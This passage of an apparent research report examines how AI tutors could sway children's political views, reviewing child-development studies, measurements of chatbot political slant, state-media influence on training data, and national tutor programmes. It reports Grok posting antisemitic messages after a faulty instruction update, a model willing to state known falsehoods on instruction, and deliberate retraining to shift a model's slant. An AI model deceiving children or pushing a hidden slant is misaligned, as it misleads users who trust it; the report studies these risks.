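Young adults may also change their views more just because more happens to them. They leave home, start work and meet people with different views. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tested this possibility by comparing how people of different ages reacted to the Watergate scandal, holding their exposure to it constant. Young adults still reacted more strongly.

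Studies that start with younger people also point to the teens as the formative years. *The formation of party preference in adolescence and early adulthood* (Rekker, Keijsers and colleagues, 2019) followed 3,394 Dutch youths aged 12 to 25 and found that the most formative age for party preference was about 18. But preferences were already fairly stable over six years in early adolescence, and they became more stable with age. *Political attitudes in adolescence and emerging adulthood* (2015), by the same team, found that views on economic equality and ethnic minorities became less extreme and more stable with age. *Young Europeans*, a study of how strongly adolescents identify with Europe, found that the stability of this identification jumped at around 14 and 17.

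Some differences in political trust appear before adulthood. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a study of trust in institutions, cites research on Belgian students aged 16 to 21. Those who went on to higher education differed in political trust from those who did not, but the gap already existed at 16, before any of them had enrolled.

In much of this research, "stable" means that people keep their place relative to others of the same age, so that the most trusting 14-year-olds are still the most trusting at 16. If a tutor moved every student in a school 5 points to the left, their ranking would stay the same and their attitudes would look stable. So stable attitudes in teenagers don't rule out a large influence from something they all share. The Chinese textbooks and the Haryana lessons both changed teenagers' attitudes.

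### What ten-year-olds already think

Political scientists long assumed that young children had no real views on policy, and mostly didn't ask about them. In *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026) surveyed 228 children in North Carolina, nearly all aged 10 to 12, and 173 of their parents. The researchers used the wording of adult surveys and told the children that "don't know" was an acceptable answer.

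On each issue, more than half the children gave an opinion. Only 8% had no view of Donald Trump, while 48% had none on whether the government should reduce inequality. The children had more trouble with political labels. When asked for their party, 36% said they didn't know or skipped the question, and about 70% didn't know whether they were liberal or conservative. Tulane University's *When Does Political Partisanship Form?* describes an earlier survey, from 2017, in which 46% of children said they didn't know which party they preferred.

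A child can give an answer without having a settled opinion. One test is whether a person's answers fit together, as when someone who favours strict gun laws also favours more immigration. A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict another, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. The average correlation between two answers was 0.47 among the parents and 0.40 in a national sample of adults, but only 0.24 among the children.

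This sample probably makes American children look more political than they are. About 95% of the parents had a university degree, more than half had a household income of at least $150,000, and the survey began a month before a presidential election.

Hostility to the other party seems to develop earlier than a consistent set of policy views. Tyler and Iyengar's *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents* found that American adolescents are now as polarized as adults and distrust the opposing party far more than adolescents did in 1980. Polarization levels off by age 11, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Kids Are Also Polarized* (2021). In the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, young children tended to think well of anyone in authority.

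A child who has no opinion on a subject could be easy to persuade because she has no existing view to defend. Ten-year-olds lack settled opinions on most policy questions, much like the Massachusetts voters who discussed psychedelics with a chatbot, though they probably do have opinions about Trump.

But a child who forms a view in one conversation may change it in the next. Keskintürk and colleagues surveyed each child once, so they can't tell which opinions will last. According to Duke Today's *A New Study Asks* (2025), the team plans to survey the children every two years until they can vote.

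Changing children's values may have a more lasting effect on their politics. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes the common view that in middle childhood, children copy the priorities of people who matter to them, then settle on their own in adolescence. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026), in *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood*, found that the values of 10- to 12-year-olds strongly predicted their political preferences. For one dimension of values, this held after the researchers adjusted for the parents' values and politics. A tutor that changed what a child considers fair might therefore affect her politics without mentioning a party. That assumes values form first and then shape political preferences, which a single survey can't establish.

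### Robots that gave the wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a volunteer with a group of actors and asked everyone which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when all the actors gave the same wrong answer, the volunteers went along with them about a third of the time. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the test with three humanoid robots in place of the actors. The robots, each 58 centimetres tall, answered aloud before the participant and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

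Sixty adults took the test, 20 alone, 20 with human actors and 20 with the robots. The actors made the adults' answers much worse in the 12 trick rounds. The robots had no detectable effect (p = 0.48), and the adults tested with them did slightly better than those tested alone.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots made more mistakes in the trick rounds (p = 0.002), and 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. They did no worse in the other rounds, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. The University of Plymouth, where the study took place, reports scores of 87% for children alone and 75% for children with robots, a difference of one or two mistakes per child.

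This is fairly direct evidence that a machine can sway children when it can't sway adults. The size of the age difference is uncertain, though, because the researchers tested the adults in a university laboratory and the children at their primary school, and analysed the two groups separately. No children took the test with other children, so we can't tell whether the robots influenced them more or less than classmates would.

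The children who agreed with the robots may not have believed them. A child can see that line B is too short and still say "B" to avoid standing out. Vollmer and colleagues designed their test to measure this kind of public agreement, but a child usually talks to a tutor alone. In Asch's research, people conformed less when they wrote their answers privately, and conformity fell sharply when one other member of the group dissented. A parent who disagrees with a tutor could have the same effect as that dissenter.

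Vollmer and colleagues also consider whether the children were deferring to the adult who ran the test. The experimenter introduced the robots as Snap, Crackle and Pop and treated them like participants. If that gave the robots authority, a tutor that a teacher assigns to the whole class would have authority too.

### A doll that said hitting was OK

In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Williams, Breazeal and colleagues asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 five questions on a tablet about whether certain actions were OK. Two were moral questions, about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare.

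The children then answered the same questions again. Fourteen answered with an adult and 12 with a talking doll called My Friend Cayla, just after playing tic-tac-toe with that adult or doll. The doll looks like a toddler, and a researcher controlled its speech from a phone. Before each answer, the adult or doll said that the behaviour was OK, even when the question was about hitting, but did not argue if the child disagreed. The other 14 children answered again with nobody trying to influence them.

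The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK". The table shows how likely a difference at least as large as the one they found would be if the adult or the doll had no effect.

| Questions | Adult compared with no influence | Doll compared with no influence |
|---|---|---|
| All five | p = 0.004 | p = 0.048 |
| Moral | p = 0.208 | p = 0.033 |
| Conventions | p = 0.012 | p = 0.142 |

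At the usual 0.05 significance threshold, the doll changed only children's moral answers, and the adult changed only their answers about conventions. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because children normally give way more easily on conventions than on moral questions. One explanation they suggest is that some children were testing the doll to see what it would do.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. Only 12 children had the doll, and the study made six comparisons, so one or two p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence. The doll's reported median effect on moral questions is zero, which suggests that at least half of those children changed neither moral answer. The study therefore can't show that the doll influenced morals more than manners. The evidence for the adult's overall effect is stronger.

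The doll had little or no effect when it encouraged children to break a rule. A researcher gave each of 31 children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look, and left for up to five minutes. Once a minute, an adult or the doll encouraged some of the children to open the box. Six of the 12 children with the adult gave in. One boy with the doll moved the box out of the way and told the doll it was "being very naughty". The eight children with the doll waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds, about as long as children who had no one tempting them.

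Many of the children seem to have treated the doll as a younger child who needed correcting. An AI tutor knows the answers and marks the work, so a child is more likely to treat it as a teacher. Williams and colleagues expect that a machine would have more influence if it had an adult voice or if children spent more time with it, but they did not test either.

*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) summarises an experiment by Ali and colleagues on children's generosity, in which chatbots and robots swayed children more than humans did. But in Williams and colleagues' study the adult had the stronger effect, so it isn't safe to assume that children generally trust machines either more or less than they trust people.

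### Chatbots that talk like friends

In earlier research that Williams and colleagues cite, children aged 4 to 10 saw voice assistants and internet-connected toys as friendly and trustworthy, without necessarily understanding how they work. But children's opinions of a machine may be a poor guide to how much it influences them. One boy rejected the doll's advice on every question, then rated the doll as always truthful. Across the group, ratings of the doll's truthfulness did not correlate with whether children followed its advice.

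The way a chatbot talks affects how much adolescents trust it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two conversations written by GPT-4.5 to 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Both conversations were about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, telling the student that it cared and had her back. In the other, it was kind but impersonal and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

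Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of the adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot and 14% the impersonal one, while 53% of the parents preferred the friendly one for their children and 29% the impersonal one. On scales from 1 to 5, adolescents rated the friendly chatbot higher on emotional closeness (3.62 compared with 2.83) and on trust (3.95 compared with 3.64). The result for closeness is much firmer, because trust is not among the effects that Kim and colleagues list as surviving further statistical checks.

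Adolescents rated the friendly chatbot 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a larger gap than the one for trust. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but that is not good evidence for the paper's conclusion that they found the two chatbots about equally helpful. If that conclusion were right, a tutor could drop the friendly manner without seeming less helpful.

Adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the impersonal one or liked both, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. They also reported more stress and anxiety, but only compared with the roughly 35 who preferred the impersonal one. Their relationships with other children were worse only compared with those of adolescents who liked both. Depression did not differ clearly between the groups.

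Kim and colleagues describe the friendly style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. The comparison is fair, but two thirds of the adolescents preferred this style, and their average anxiety score was 51, close to the average of 50 for American children. The typical adolescent who prefers a friendly chatbot is therefore not unusually anxious. The survey also can't show whether unhappiness draws children to such chatbots or whether something else explains both the unhappiness and the preference.

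The children who most want an AI tutor to be their friend may also have the fewest people around to contradict it. A lonely child who spends longer with a friendly tutor would also be exposed to more of any slant it has. A developer could reduce children's attachment by having the tutor remind them that it isn't a person. Kim and colleagues cite research by van Straten and colleagues in which children trusted robots less and felt less close to them when the robots acknowledged their lack of human qualities.

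None of these studies had children talk to a current language model and then measured their beliefs. The robots and the doll gave scripted answers, and the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study read conversations without taking part in them. A direct test would randomly assign children of different ages to tutors with different slants, have them do ordinary homework with those tutors, and survey them months later alongside adults who had used the same tutors. Until researchers do this, any estimate of how much more or less persuadable children are than adults is a guess.

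### What parents pass on

Parents are the main influence a tutor would compete with, and they seem to pass on party loyalty more reliably than opinions on issues. In North Carolina, children's views of the candidates and parties closely matched their parents' views. Their views also matched fairly well on abortion, immigration and guns. On most of the remaining issues the correlation was below about 0.25, so a parent's answer accounts for less than about 6% of the variation in children's answers.

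Among parents who had a party, 53% had a child who named the same one. Many of the other children named no party rather than a different one. In the Netherlands, Rekker and colleagues found that parents remained important for young people's party preference even as young people's own opinions came to matter more. Tyler and Iyengar found that adolescents were more polarized when their parents were polarized and they shared their parents' party.

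The classic American evidence comes from families that Kent Jennings and his colleagues first interviewed in 1965, when the children were finishing high school. Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers concluded in 2009 that parents passed on their politics most successfully when they cared about politics and gave consistent signals. Children who had adopted their parents' views by the end of high school also had more stable views as young adults. If the same pattern applies to AI tutors, the children of politically engaged parents should be the hardest to influence.

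Keskintürk and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but found that children's views were no closer to their parents' when the parents were interested in politics, and only modestly closer when the parents knew a lot about it. Their sample was small and unusually well educated. The children were also much younger than Jennings's high school seniors, so both findings may be right for their own age groups.

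A match between parent and child doesn't prove that the parent taught the child anything. They share genes and a neighbourhood, and twin studies can separate genes from the rest. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar opinions, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes:

genetic share = 2 × (rI − rF)

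shared upbringing = 2 × rF − rI

Here rI is the correlation between identical twins' answers and rF is the correlation between fraternal twins' answers. If these were 0.60 and 0.45, genes would account for 30% of the variation and shared upbringing for another 30%. The remaining 40% would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. Critics dispute the method's assumption that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics.

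A 2005 twin study by John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found that genes had a considerable influence on adults' political opinions, while party loyalty depended more on upbringing. In 2009, Peter Hatemi and colleagues compared twins of different ages. In childhood and adolescence, genes explained little of the variation in political attitudes, and shared upbringing became more important as the children grew up. Genetic influence appeared in early adulthood, among people who had left their parents' home.

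The home environment therefore seems to influence children while they live in it, and some of that influence fades when they leave. A tutor's influence could fade in the same way once a student stops using it. But "shared upbringing" covers everything in twins' environment that makes them alike, including their school. If both twins used the same slanted tutor, a twin study could not separate its effect from their parents'.

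### Where a tutor would have most room

A tutor that tried to change which political party a child supports would be competing with her parents on the subject where their influence is greatest. Parents and children agree much less on inequality or the environment, so a tutor could instead influence views that parents have done less to shape. Homework covers many such subjects. For example, a family with strong feelings about the president may never have discussed whether shipyard workers in 1919 were right to strike.

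The gap may be smaller than the weak correlations imply. Some children were probably guessing, which would weaken the correlations. A parent's influence could also show up only when the child is old enough to understand the issue.

Evidence from human teaching is mixed on whether lessons work best when families do less to teach the same values. Children whose mothers scored low on generosity and trust benefited most from the German mentors, but parents' attitudes made no detectable difference to the effect of the gender lessons in Haryana.

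A tutor that makes up for a lack of political discussion at home might also make such discussion rarer. A child who would have asked her father why the workers went on strike may ask the tutor instead, which is quicker and more patient. Her father then doesn't give his own explanation, and he may not find out that she asked.

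## Which way do AI tutors lean, and who decides?

In most tests, the big American AI models lean left of the American political center. Results differ on how far, and they differ most for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. All of the tests were done on general models and chatbots, not tutors made for schools. The instructions and course material given to a tutor can strengthen the model's lean, cancel it or replace it with a different one.

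### Questionnaires with no neutral answer

The simplest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place a person on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In early 2026, Danish researchers gave chatbots the questionnaires that match voters to election candidates. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports their conclusion that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

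Quizzes make it easy to compare models, but many models don't give a usable answer unless forced to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the compass test to ten models without requiring them to pick an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of these unusable replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

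Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier studies and found that ten had pushed models to pick an option. When they did the same, with prompts such as "or I will lose my job", trivial changes in wording altered the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test. Rewording the question could move a model on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

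The two models in the rewording test, both now very old, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter however the questions were worded, so the direction of their lean was more stable than its size. Answers changed again when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and let models write freely, which is how a tutor answers a child. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people use a particular product and limiting any conclusion to that use. For a tutor, this would mean testing it on homework questions.

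### Open questions and public opinion

The Washington Post ran a test closer to ordinary use in 2026, putting political questions to six models and classifying the arguments in each reply as left-leaning or right-leaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies and only right-leaning arguments in one reply, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, also leaned left more often than not, despite their conservative image. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, which carries the Post's article, notes that such results can conflict with the companies' promises.

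The Post limited each reply to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. A tutor explaining a topic would usually write more. But Gemini gave both sides within the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain GPT-5.5's result.

Forum AI reached a different conclusion about Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it doesn't show how common bias is. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right.

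Researchers can also ask the public to judge political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answer on 18 of the 30 questions. One of the researchers later reported in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the public rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

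The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this study because Democrats have no obvious reason to see a Democratic bias that isn't there, whereas Republicans might expect technology companies to be biased against them. However, *Measuring perceived slant in large language models*, which reports the study, cautions that people may see accurate information as slanted. Some parents might think a tutor is biased if it tells their child that humans developed from earlier animals, and a company that tried to satisfy them would make the tutor teach biology less accurately.

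### What the companies measure

AI labs also test their own models, and they get more flattering results. Anthropic sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays praising the Democrats' healthcare policy and the Republicans'. Another AI model then judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives results for six models on 1,350 pairs of requests.

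| Test | OpenAI's model | Google's Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2026: arguments in short replies | Mostly left only | Both sides in 93% of replies | Left more often than not |
| Forum AI, 2026: answers about the news | Biased answers leaned left | Biased answers leaned left | Biased answers mostly leaned right |
| Public ratings, 2025 | Most slanted, to the left | Most neutral | Most left-wing in a later update |
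| Anthropic, 2025: equal treatment of paired requests | 89% | 97% | 96% |

Some of the disagreement in the table comes from comparing different versions of each model, and Grok may have changed more than the others. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. A school that checked Grok's answers before adopting it might therefore have to check them again a few months later.

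The methods also measure different things. A model could write equally good essays for the Seattle strikers and for the mayor, and score 100% on Anthropic's test, but still mention only low wages when a child asks why the workers went on strike. Most homework questions don't take a political side, so paired requests reveal little about how a model answers them. Paired requests would be better at detecting the unequal marking described earlier.

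Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the company's test without special instructions, up from 94.9% for the previous version. The refusal rate for political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user.

An AI model assigns these scores, so they depend on how that model judges fairness. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments about even-handedness, while human judges in a similar test agreed on 85%. The models' higher agreement is a sign of consistency, as Anthropic says, but they could agree with each other and miss the same bias if they share the left-leaning slant that the public sees in nearly all models. Anthropic also tested only single replies, mostly on American politics.

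The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks more like ordinary conversation. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 checks the replies for five faults, including one-sided coverage, stating political opinions as the model's own, and echoing the user's anger. Bias scores run from 0 to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than older models, the worst of which scored 0.138.

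Calm questions produced little or no bias, and angry ones produced a moderate amount. Angry liberal questions had the strongest effect. A child who asks why greedy bosses let workers starve in 1919 would probably get a more slanted answer than one who asks what caused the strike.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand were about politics, nearly a tenth of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

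OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's finding that GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments. The Post tested a newer model and required much shorter replies, but OpenAI also counted one-sided coverage as a fault, so the two tests partly measured the same thing. Overall, most of these models probably lean left by default on American political questions, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for the size of that slant in an ordinary lesson.

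### Opinions about education

A tutor's model may also favour some ways of teaching over others. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked 23 experts to rate 48 principles for AI in education, then turned each principle into three short scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.1 had to choose between every pair of scenarios ten times, in German.

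GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. If it chose one scenario over a second and the second over a third, it almost always chose the first over the third. It ranked tutors that adapt to visual impairment and explore unusual ideas high, and tutors that sort students by performance low. The scenario it ranked lowest, by a wide margin, portrayed Western culture as superior. Where the experts agreed on how to teach, GPT-5.1's choices mostly matched theirs.

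Autenrieth's main claim is that GPT-5.1 also takes firm positions where experts are divided. One of his examples is whether an AI should pass on values. Of the 17 experts in the final round, three preferred neutrality, five preferred actively teaching values and nine thought both important. GPT-5.1 strongly rejected false balance, which means presenting two views as equally well supported when they aren't. But a teacher can reject false balance about climate science and remain neutral about abortion, so the model's answer hardly shows that it took a side in the experts' disagreement.

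In the other example, which concerns emotions, only one of the 17 experts preferred an AI that gives emotional support itself, but GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotions 60% of the time, more often than those on any other theme. That average includes scenarios that follow the experts' principles and scenarios that contradict them, so it is weak evidence that the model leans toward comforting children. The study also always asked GPT-5.1 the same question and forced it to answer "A" or "B", the approach that Röttger and colleagues found unreliable.

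One of GPT-5.1's ten favourite scenarios involved asking students "Whose interests does this serve?" This is a good question for a history lesson, and experts agreed that tutors should encourage critical thinking. But it also directs attention to conflict between groups, so a tutor that asked it about every strike, law and war would teach a particular way of looking at politics.

### Changing the slant on purpose

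Anyone with some technical skill can download an open model and change its political slant. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* describes PoliTune, a method for doing this in about a day on a laptop. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral models pairs of answers to the same question, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and trained them to prefer one side. They took right-leaning material from Truth Social, a social network popular with conservatives, and left-leaning material from political discussions on Reddit. The retrained models gave more partisan answers, but the researchers had not yet tested whether those answers changed anyone's mind.

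Written instructions are easier still, as the earlier experiment with fewer than forty words showed, and they can also reduce a slant. In the study by the Polarization Research Lab, telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and people liked the answers more. A tutoring company could therefore make its product more balanced than the underlying model at almost no cost.

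Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed in its own chat app, but a footnote explains that other companies building on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. Claude Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A tutoring company probably wouldn't ask it to teach false history, but the model might comply if one did.

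In an extreme case in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a faulty update that had added old instructions, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The company removed the instructions within a day. A similar change to an AI tutor could affect all its students at once.

### State media in the training data

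Governments can influence a model through its training text, without contacting the company that makes it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matching phrases in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

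Removing government websites from the training data wouldn't solve the problem. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The rest had spread to ordinary web pages, where nothing marks them as official.

The researchers tested whether scripted Chinese news changes a model's answers by giving a small open model extra training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese media or general Chinese web text, so the political content seems to matter as well as the language.

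The researchers can't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

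The same pattern appeared across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. A repeat of the test with newer models in 38 countries, reported on co-author Solomon Messing's website, found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourable treatment. That correlation is very strong, but countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways. Because the test compares each language with English, harsher English coverage of authoritarian governments could also explain part of the gap.

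Two children could therefore ask a tutor the same question about their government in different languages and get different answers. The company might not know, especially if it tested the tutor only in English.

### Chinese law and a talking toy

In China, the government also regulates the answers directly. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. A company that offered Chinese children an AI tutor would have to follow the same rules, so the tutor's answers would probably match the politics textbook.

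Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones no more than 2.8%. Some Chinese models left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one replied that the government manages the internet according to the law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. This could be an ordinary mistake, but a child who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt it.

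Both groups of models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. That difference shrank on less sensitive topics, so poor technology is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that the law caused the refusals. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the rules took effect, but it also had academic origins, which may have made its developers less cautious.

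A tutoring company in another country could import some of these restrictions by building on a Chinese model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures. It notes that a model's region affects its training data, its languages and the rules that limit its answers. Outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

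At least one AI toy has already repeated a government's official positions. In December 2025, NBC News reported on its tests of Miiloo, a talking toy from the Chinese company Miriat that was on sale to American families. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, it said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. When asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that China censors, it called the question inappropriate and disrespectful. A few answers from one toy can't show how common this is, but they show that a toy parents may have bought for bedtime stories can bring a government's positions into homes in another country.

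### One tutor for a whole country

National programmes give a single supplier much wider reach. In December 2025, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. They also promised to develop teaching methods and datasets together. xAI would control the underlying model, while the government would have a say in the material the tutor uses.

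American tests of Grok are a poor guide to what Salvadoran children would read. Their results conflict on whether it leans left or right, and they don't cover the subjects that matter most in El Salvador, such as the government's mass arrests of suspected gang members. The findings on state media are not much help either, because Spanish-language text comes from many countries and El Salvador's own media can make up only a small part of it. If the government wanted a tutor that favoured it, it could get one more easily through the course material or the agreement with xAI.

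Estonia chose a smaller and more cautious programme. Its AI Leap, which the government and private companies fund jointly, planned to start in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, using ChatGPT Edu. The organisers also trained teachers, and planned to add vocational schools and another 38,000 students in 2026. These students are old enough to have some political views, whereas El Salvador's plan would also reach much younger children. Nearly all Estonian text comes from one country with a free press, so if the pattern that Waight and colleagues found holds, a chatbot should give the government little extra praise in Estonian.

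A teacher with strong opinions influences a few classes, and the next teacher may have different views. A national tutor would give every student the same default slant. If all schools adopted it at once, researchers would have no comparison group of similar children without it. If El Salvador introduces Grok in some schools before others, researchers could measure its effect on students' beliefs much as they did for China's textbooks, as long as someone surveys the students before the last schools receive it.

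## How large could the effect of an AI tutor be?

An ordinary homework tutor with a default slant would probably move a child's opinions on the subjects it covers by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD), or about 1 point on a 100-point scale. A compulsory tutor that taught an official line might move them by 0.05 to 0.2 SD. A tutor that a company or government had optimized to persuade might move opinions on a single issue by as much as 0.4 SD. No study has measured any of these effects. The figures are this report's own estimates, based on the results already described and several guesses, and different guesses would give different answers.

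All of them depend on how much children use AI tutors. So far, most children use them very little.

### How much children use AI tutors

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. For two school years, students in randomly chosen grades at 18 Tennessee middle schools spent their remedial math sessions on Khan Academy, where they could open the AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. They practised for about 30 minutes a week but had only 1.7 chats a week with Khanmigo and sent about four messages in each.

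In the second year, the median student wrote to Khanmigo on a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not write more often.

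Younger children used a reading tutor even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran trials in two school districts that set aside at least two half-hour sessions a week for an AI literacy platform. Among children who worked without a human helper, only 61% in the first district and 53% in the second ever used it. Average use in this group was about 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. Providing a human helper to keep the children engaged added only 1 minute in the first district and about 4 in the second.

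Both trials gave students time to use the tutor, and use seems to be even lower without it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 52% of the university instructors described use that was uneven or lower than they had expected. One found that students ignored the tools unless using them earned bonus points or was required for class.

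More students may start using AI tutors. Khan Academy planned to release a redesigned Khanmigo to all its partner districts in summer 2026. The new version offers help before a student asks for it. Some American states are spending millions of dollars on AI tutors, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, and Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students.

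Children use general chatbots far more than dedicated tutors. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo, or about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed. In surveys by the research organisation RAND, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk SLG.

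Many of these students use AI only occasionally. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten American teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 45% had never used one for schoolwork.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how many minutes children spend on AI apps. It tracked 6,488 children between September 2024 and April 2025, using an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. About a third of the children used an AI app. Those who did spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on it, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds. A few heavy users raised the mean, and the heaviest averaged nearly three hours a day. These figures mostly count time spent typing, so they leave out much of the time children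 spend reading the replies, and they probably miss use on school laptops.

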